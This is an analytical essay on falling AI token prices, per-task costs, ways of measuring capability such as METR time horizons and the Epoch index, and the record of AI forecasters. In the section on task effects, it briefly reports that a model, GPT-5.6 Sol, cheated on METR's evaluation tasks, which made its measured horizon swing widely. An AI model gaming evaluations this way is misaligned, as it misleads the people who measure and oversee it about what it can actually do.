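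The figure of 3 to 18 is much less certain than the one for fixed scores, because few models set a record. Gundlach and colleagues had seven record-holders for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. The trend also includes a one-off change, the arrival of reasoning models, which made long answers useful for the first time. It can't continue at close to this pace for many years. If the price grew tenfold a year, a $10 task would cost $10,000 after three years, and few buyers would pay that for a slightly better answer.

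### The price of a finished task

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that these rising costs will be hard to escape. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One shows how the model's score on a mathematics test rose with the computation used to answer, and the other shows how it rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for training raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that slower rate, going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much computation.

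Reinforcement learning was still good value at first, because companies had spent so little on it that they could multiply that spending many times and barely change the total cost of training. Ord thinks this phase is nearly over. Once a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Further gains would then have to come mainly from letting models work longer on each answer. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so having more users doesn't lower the inference cost of each answer.

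In December 2025, Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, applied this concern to METR's time horizons. He asked what a model costs per hour of human work that it replaces:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's 50% time horizon / length of that task in human hours

He read the costs off a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with its budget. Models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical points, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost far more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

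By definition, the model fails half of these tasks. If users can spot the failures and retry, GPT-5's price per finished task is twice its price per attempt, or about $20 for a 45-minute task that a person would do for $90. Finishing a two-hour task costs $480 with GPT-5, compared with $240 for a person. On these figures, whether the model saves money depends on how close the task is to the limit of its ability.

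Ord concludes that there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending. He acknowledges that his sample is small and that much of the upward trend in costs comes from some OpenAI models whose prices METR had estimated from those of the expensive o1. The true costs of these models could be several times lower.

His method probably overstates costs too. The chart shows the budget a model needs per task to reach a given time horizon, and that budget has to cover the longest tasks the model completes, which can take a person several times as long as the horizon. Dividing a budget set by four-hour tasks by a horizon of an hour and a half therefore overstates the cost per hour. A later forum analysis of METR's individual runs instead used the cost of successful attempts at tasks near each model's horizon. It found that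 these attempts cost about 3% as much as human labour, with no upward trend across models. That approach has the opposite bias, since models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks, but it casts doubt on a steep rise in hourly costs.

In a February 2026 reply to Ord, Denain agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, and that users pay for those answers each time. His main objection is that Ord compared only models that were among the best when they came out, so the comparison can't show how prices change afterwards. Developers train smaller models on the answers of larger ones and teach models to reason more briefly, while better software and chips make each token cheaper to produce. If prices fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Denain also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning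 limited, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts. He adds that better training methods could make the curve steeper.

He cautions that the decline may slow, because there is probably a size below which a model cannot be a good general-purpose agent, however well its developers distil it. He adds that distilled models seem more brittle than the originals and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of a fixed score may fall faster than the price of equally dependable work.

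Kaliaperumal's comparison of GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5, the flagship that OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier, supports the second caution. Luna costs a fifth as much per token. It outscored GPT-5.5 on seven of ten benchmarks of agentic and professional work, where models carry out longer jobs with less supervision, but on only nine of the 23 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for both. On a test of recalling details from very long documents, Luna scored 41% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. The token price of flagship-level work therefore fell by 80% in less than three months for some professional tasks, but not for tasks that depend on such recall, such as keeping track of a long legal case file.

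Ord and Denain mostly describe different users. Someone who always wants the best available result has to pay the price that worries Ord, every year and on every task, while someone with a fixed need can wait for the price drops that Denain describes. They do disagree about how far each new ability depends on longer answers, and the published charts can't settle that.

### Which prices to extrapolate

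The fixed-capability price is the closest of the four to the price of a solar module. Its unit, a benchmark score, is constant. The price has fallen at every score that Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues measured, and some of the decline remains after removing the effects of hardware and competition. But solar forecasters had more than 40 years of prices for one product, while each score has its own price series, which starts when a model first reaches that score and may end within a few years as the benchmark saturates or hosts withdraw old models. Gundlach and colleagues saw some prices rise when cheap hosts stopped offering old models, and they excluded those rises.

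Companies that are satisfied with a model they already use for a routine job can extrapolate this price for a year or two. They should use the rate for their own level of difficulty, which for easy work may be closer to a 1.7-fold fall per year than a tenfold one. For a mid-range GPQA score, the 90% interval for the yearly fall runs from 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold, so if the trend holds, the price after two years could be anywhere from 6 to 133 times lower. A company that would profit even if the price fell only sixfold can plan on that fall. It should also test each cheaper model on its own work before switching, because models with equal benchmark scores may not be equally reliable.

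Officials can use the same series to estimate how soon many more people will be able to afford an ability that only well-funded laboratories can afford today. For them, the cautious assumption is that prices will fall at the fast end of the range.

Research groups and companies that need the best model available have no comparable trend to rely on. The list prices of flagship models depend on each seller's strategy, and the number of tokens per task depends on how the next generation of models works. These buyers would do better to set a budget and ask what the best model within it can do.

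Investors in data centres need to forecast revenue, which is the effective token price multiplied by the number of tokens sold. On OpenRouter, the price fell 83% between January and November 2026, but use grew 44-fold, so spending rose 7.6-fold. An investor who extrapolated only the price would have predicted a collapse in revenue. In the last four weeks of that period, use grew by 39% but spending barely rose, which an investor extrapolating the earlier growth in spending would not have predicted.

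Forecasters of automation need the price per finished task, but there is no dependable series of those prices yet. When Ord asked METR for its costs, METR explained that it lets models run well past the point where more spending helps, so its total spending is higher than the results required. A usable series would need to include the cost of both successful and failed attempts at the same tasks for several generations of models.

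## Measuring capability without a natural unit

Tracking a fixed-capability price means holding a benchmark score constant and measuring how the price of reaching it changes. Forecasters who want to predict what models will be able to do have to track the score itself, which is a poor basis for extrapolating trends.

AI scores have risen faster on Tier 4 of FrontierMath than on Humanity's Last Exam, though both are among the hardest tests. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, which means that scores were too near the maximum to separate the best models. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many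 disciplines. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025), reported a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

| | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the two scores | 14 months | 22 months |
| Average rise per month | 6.6 points | 3.0 points |
| Score multiplied by | 20 | 9 |
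| Odds of a right answer multiplied by | 770 | 33 |
| Error rate divided by | 40 | 3.6 |

If FrontierMath scores had kept rising at their average pace, they would have passed 100% within two weeks of the record. But a forecaster in July 2025 had no past scores to extend, because the tier was new. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2035, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough to challenge them. New tests also replace old ones. Humanity's Last Exam already has a refined version with 1,000 questions, and its scores start a new series.

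The table also shows how arbitrary the scale is. Measured by raw score, models improved about twice as much on FrontierMath as on Humanity's Last Exam, but measured by error rate, they improved 11 times as much. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that a higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but can't show how much better. The last few points on a test could account for nearly all of a system's value or very little of it, depending on the task. An autopilot may be useless until its errors almost vanish, while a system that makes scientific discoveries would be valuable even if most of its attempts failed.

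### Human time as a yardstick

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures capability in human working time, a unit that comes from outside the test. Working time has no maximum, so the scale can't saturate, although any particular set of tasks can.

METR's second task suite, in use from January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take people from about a second to 30 hours. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, generally gives them the same instructions as the models, and times them. According to Nguyen and Fithian, about four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

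Each model attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the task's human time, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 80% gives

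80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model has a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task. These are averages over tasks that can differ widely in difficulty even when they are of similar length. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

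Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists recent values from METR's data file, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
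| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

METR first published an estimate of more than 14 hours for Opus 4.6, then lowered it to 12 in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in the fit that had made every curve too shallow. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.4 at a 50% success rate but only 1.4 at 80%, so the measured size of a single advance depends on the success rate. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both rates.

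### How the tasks affect the trend

In March 2025, METR reported that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since 2023, but how much faster depends on the tasks. METR later expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and retested many of the same models. The table gives the doubling time on each suite, with the equivalent annual growth in brackets.

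| Models released | Original tasks | Second suite |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (3.6-fold) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| From 2023 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The first row shows no change partly because METR kept its original estimates for models released before 2023. In the other rows, the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5. If the rates in the last row held for two years, horizons would grow about 100-fold on the original tasks and 300-fold on the second suite. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites don't measure exactly the same thing.

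The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It thinks 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of that figure.

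A few tasks can change the result substantially. Excluding the roughly 15% of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because it did so well on a handful of them, which were machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems.

A model can get a lower time horizon by performing better. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The model's real failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and with no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain its far end, the flatter curve crossed 50% at a longer task length.

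METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because so few of its tasks are that long. Metavert puts the number at five out of 228. Cheating made the problem worse in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

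The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR overestimated the human time for every task by the same proportion, every horizon would rise by that proportion and the growth rate would stay the same. These results don't cover the choice of tasks, which changed the doubling time by about a fifth. Timing errors would also distort the growth rate if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

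### METR's update of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is evidence against the two-part curve of Ge and colleagues, on which growth would flatten after July 2026 without another advance as large as reasoning.

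Models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A program could check the answers to all of METR's original tasks, which made them easy to mark and may also have made them unusually easy to improve on.

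### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index gets round the ceiling on each test by combining many of them. It treats each score as the result of a contest between a model and a benchmark. Lewis sets out the equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to that difficulty. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once.

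An invented example shows how this links benchmarks of very different difficulty. Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easy one, an old model scores 27% and a middling model scores 88%, which puts them 3 units apart. On the hard one, the middling model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%, which puts them 2 units apart. The new model is therefore 5 units above the old one, even though the two were never scored on the same benchmark. If α for the hard benchmark were really 2, the gap on that benchmark would be 1 unit and the total would be 4, so the result depends heavily on the estimate of α.

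Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The size of a point is a convention. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ratio of 14 to 6, but the ratio does depend on the shape assumed for the curve fitted to benchmark data. Lewis notes that other curves can fit the data just as well and would space the models differently.

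He considers that a minor problem, because the broad picture would look much the same. He worries more that people design benchmarks to suit the models available at the time. AI progress could slow while each new test covered a narrower range of ability, so that small gains still produced big jumps in score. The index can reveal such a slowdown only if we assume that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, stretched or shifted. Without that assumption, we can use the scores to rank the models but not to measure how far apart they are.

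METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times and says that Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index has roughly doubled in pace since October 2025. "Twice as fast" has a clear meaning only if a point near the top of the index represents as much improvement as a point lower down. METR also used other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge how well that evidence supports the estimate.

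### What a straight line means

Any quantity that keeps rising will form a straight line on a suitable scale. For example, if the value of each score is the date a model first reached it, progress necessarily looks perfectly steady. A straight line through old data is therefore weak evidence of a law. The evidence is stronger if people fix the scale first and later models still fall on the line.

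The time horizon partly passes this test. METR chose human time as its unit in March 2025, and horizons have kept growing at least exponentially since then. Nguyen and Fithian note that calculating a horizon doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in the exponential trend. But the growth is steady only on a logarithmic scale. Lewis notes that if each extra hour counted as an equal gain in capability, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all previous progress in AI. By METR's corrected figures, that step was 7.1 hours, compared with 4.9 hours for everything before it.

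Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's chart almost exactly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore track general skill at this set of tasks better than it tracks task length. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relation between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks, so the trend line could bend with a new set of tasks even if models kept improving as steadily as before.

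The watt is a fixed unit, so solar analysts could add each year's price without remeasuring old panels or rebuilding the series during the forecast period. METR, by contrast, changed its tasks twice and corrected its fit once in the 20 months after March 2025. Anyone who predicted in 2025 what METR's time horizon would be at the end of 2026 now has to compare that prediction with a figure from different tasks.

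Defenders of these measures can reply that several of them rise together. The time horizon and the Epoch index use different methods, and both began rising faster around the time reasoning models arrived. In Epoch AI's earlier comparison, three of four measures sped up. A quirk in one test could not produce that pattern, so models have very likely improved quickly at the kinds of work these tests contain.

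Agreement among the measures is weaker evidence about the rate, because they aren't fully independent. They cover many of the same models, and test designers everywhere aim for tasks that are hard but not impossible for current models. Lewis thinks a shared artefact of this kind could explain the 2024 speed-up, but he doesn't show that it does, and nobody has a scale of true capability that could settle the question.

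Even two measures that agree on direction can be hard to convert into each other. If the index rises 14 points a year, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 5 points when horizons double every 131 days, but only 3.4 points when they double every 89 days. A model that gained 20 points on the index would have a horizon 16 times longer at the first rate and 59 times longer at the second. Forecasters have had to rely on such conversions for models that METR's older tasks couldn't measure.

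*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons converted in this way with figures from inside AI companies. Naam's 2011 solar forecast proved too cautious, but he argues that AI extrapolations are too aggressive. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, but METR had already found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

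If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings of 131 days each, models would reach a given horizon in real work about 22 months after reaching it on the tests. Forecasters could still use the test trend by adding that delay. But Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, adding a fixed delay to a forecast of test results won't give an accurate forecast of useful work.

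## How AI forecasters have done against the trend

Most scored AI forecasts concern benchmark results, dates and revenue, not useful work inside companies. These forecasts are the evidence for premise 4, which holds that AI experts, like energy experts, expect too little progress. Premise 4 doesn't imply that trend lines beat experts or that trend lines are accurate, though people who cite solar often claim one or the other. Experts who are too cautious can still beat a trend line that predicts even less progress. A trend line can also be wrong even when it beats the experts, as it was for most of the energy technologies that Meng and colleagues studied.

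### A tournament on AI and clean technology

In 2022, the same 169 people forecast both AI and clean technology in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in one of the subjects. Others were superforecasters, people whose predictions had been very accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

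Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
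| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely, so the forecasters' misses are closer to one large error than to four. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

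The same people were too optimistic about clean technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The two groups' medians were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, which is 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Making these forecasts more optimistic because past solar forecasts had been too pessimistic would have made them less accurate.

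The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Their forecasts of AI spending also look too low. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, the blog where Ajeya Cotra publishes, both the experts and the superforecasters thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100–180 million. The post predicts that a run will probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who checked the tournament's full report found that the experts' initial estimates were much higher than the superforecasters', but that the experts lowered them after discussion. The tournament rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, and on this question the arguments seem to have moved the experts in the wrong direction.

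The institute also scored two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

This is weaker support for trend lines than it sounds. The institute points out that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. People can hardly do better than a rule on such questions. Someone who gives a 5% chance to an event that never happens loses a little accuracy, while a rule that predicts no change is exactly right. The no-change rule would have done terribly on the AI benchmarks, so its good overall result must come from other questions. Because the comparison pools all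 the subjects, we can't tell from it whether the trend rule beat people on AI.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes an AI newsletter, asked its readers to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, where a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench tests hacking, and OSWorld tests simple computer use. The last column shows the rise in the median forecast as a share of the actual rise.

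| Quantity | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of the rise forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

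These are good forecasts for benchmarks, apart from Cybench. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and raised the record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Extrapolating from the jump would have given an even higher forecast. Epoch AI's analyst had expected well over 50% and considered 75% reasonable.

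Epoch AI thinks many respondents' Cybench forecasts were too low partly because they reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending its past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected that developers would optimise their models for the test and that scores would climb quickly towards the maximum. Epoch AI agrees with both arguments and is slightly puzzled that the forecast was still too high.

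Many respondents did use a trend to forecast revenue, but their forecasts were too low. They multiplied the starting figure by two or three, in line with past growth. But the survey's starting figure relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling that gives $19.2 billion, far below the outcome, because revenue grew 4.8-fold in 2025. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated baseline and the underestimated growth rate each account for about half of the error. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that many recent solar projections also started from outdated costs.

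Respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The 421 respondents were far from a typical group of AI experts. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, but most had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end in something like human extinction. Epoch AI describes them as probably more optimistic about the near-term pace of AI than almost anyone else in the world. Their results show that some people who expected rapid progress were right about benchmarks, but are weak evidence of how accurate the field as a whole has been.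 Respondents who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected this later.

About a third of respondents also gave ranges meant to contain the answer 80% of the time. Their ranges for the five benchmarks contained it about 81% of the time on average, whereas the energy experts' ranges had been much too narrow. The respondents' revenue ranges contained the answer only 58% of the time.

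### A panel of prominent experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is made up of people whom governments might consult. The 339 members described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, and computer scientists gave much the same forecasts as economists.

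Several of these forecasts already look too low. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, models had saturated even the hardest tier, so they had very probably passed 75% on the easier ones, about four years early.

In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. But the set had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved only three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no model had solved before. The median forecast for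 2026 corresponds to about two problems, so the experts missed by about three.

The panel's median forecasts of METR's time horizons were below the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the longest would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The experts' figure implies one doubling every 216 days. METR's long-run trend, with a doubling every 196 days, would have given 3.7 hours, and its trend since 2023, with a doubling every 131 days, would have given 5.8.

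On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Models had nearly reached the year-end forecast in 18 days. The estimate is noisy, but the forecast would be right only if models improved little over another seven months.

The panel's forecasts differed more from the trend over longer periods. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks at an 80% success rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. From the same starting point, METR's long-run trend would reach eight hours in August 2027, and its trend since 2023 would reach it in March 2027. The superforecasters were closer to the trend than the experts, although they had been the more cautious group on AI in the 2022 tournament.

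### The panel's forecast on mathematics

In August and September 2025, the institute asked LEAP about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of them. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving another, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis (djbinder, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, 2026).

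The forecast for 2027 will probably still score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, which it cannot do until at least two years after publication. A solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Mayland put the chance at 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. Equally low 2027 forecasts from people who thought AI could not do such mathematics will score as well as his.

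Panellists used both kinds of reasoning in their comments. Some cited the two-year rule. Others argued that current AI could only apply known techniques and that these problems required deep new concepts, or pointed out that only one of the seven had been solved in 25 years. People with high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Many panellists dismissed this as corporate talk or didn't mention it. Later press coverage suggested that he meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show whether he was right.

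A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), had a median answer of December 2035, based on only 17 people's forecasts. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, so the Riemann result may not satisfy it.

The past rate of solving open problems would have been an even worse guide. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were solved in the six months to December 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. A forecaster who extended the average rate since 1992 would have expected fewer than one solution in those six months.

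One reason is that AI changed how many problems anyone could attempt. Past rates of solution reflect the limited number of mathematicians and the years each could spend on a problem, and that limit no longer held. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI published in October after posing about 4,000 major open problems to a model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%, though OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. The success rate across all the problems was below 10%, but each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

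### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from Katja Grace, who in 2016 asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on her results, cites a study in which political experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation, but it also notes that long-run progress in solar energy, computer hardware and genomics had been very regular. AI also had some regular trends, which the paper suggests experts could use.

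*Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's review in the magazine *Asterisk*, rated the 2016 researchers' answers very well. By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast, six came later, and only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. He judged the researchers "just right", with no consistent bias in either direction.

But Planned Obsolescence notes that this balance combined slower progress than the researchers expected in games and robotics with faster progress in language and programming. Moving all the forecasts earlier or later would have improved some and made others worse. The median researcher surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, but AI was doing so by the autumn of 2026.

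Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. Nine milestones came early and none came late. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% range. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for things AI had already done. Their median forecast for AI beating top poker players was 2027, but a program had done so in 2019.

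Alexander suspects that many respondents don't calculate a date, but choose a distance from the present that sounds right for a hard but possible task, and give much the same distance whenever they are asked. If respondents say "in about six years" in both 2016 and 2022, and the event happens in 2023, the first forecast is off by about one year and the second by about five. The data partly fit this explanation. A constant distance would have made the median predicted date six years later in the second survey, and it was three years later. The IEA's solar scenarios went wrong in a similar way, since each edition started from a higher point but was again flat.

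Forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. When Grace asked in 2016 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. When she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138. Wording also caused trouble for LEAP, for which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it later corrected this because the question had asked experts to predict how the panel would judge the situation in 2030. The 23% was the share of panellists they expected to choose that scenario.

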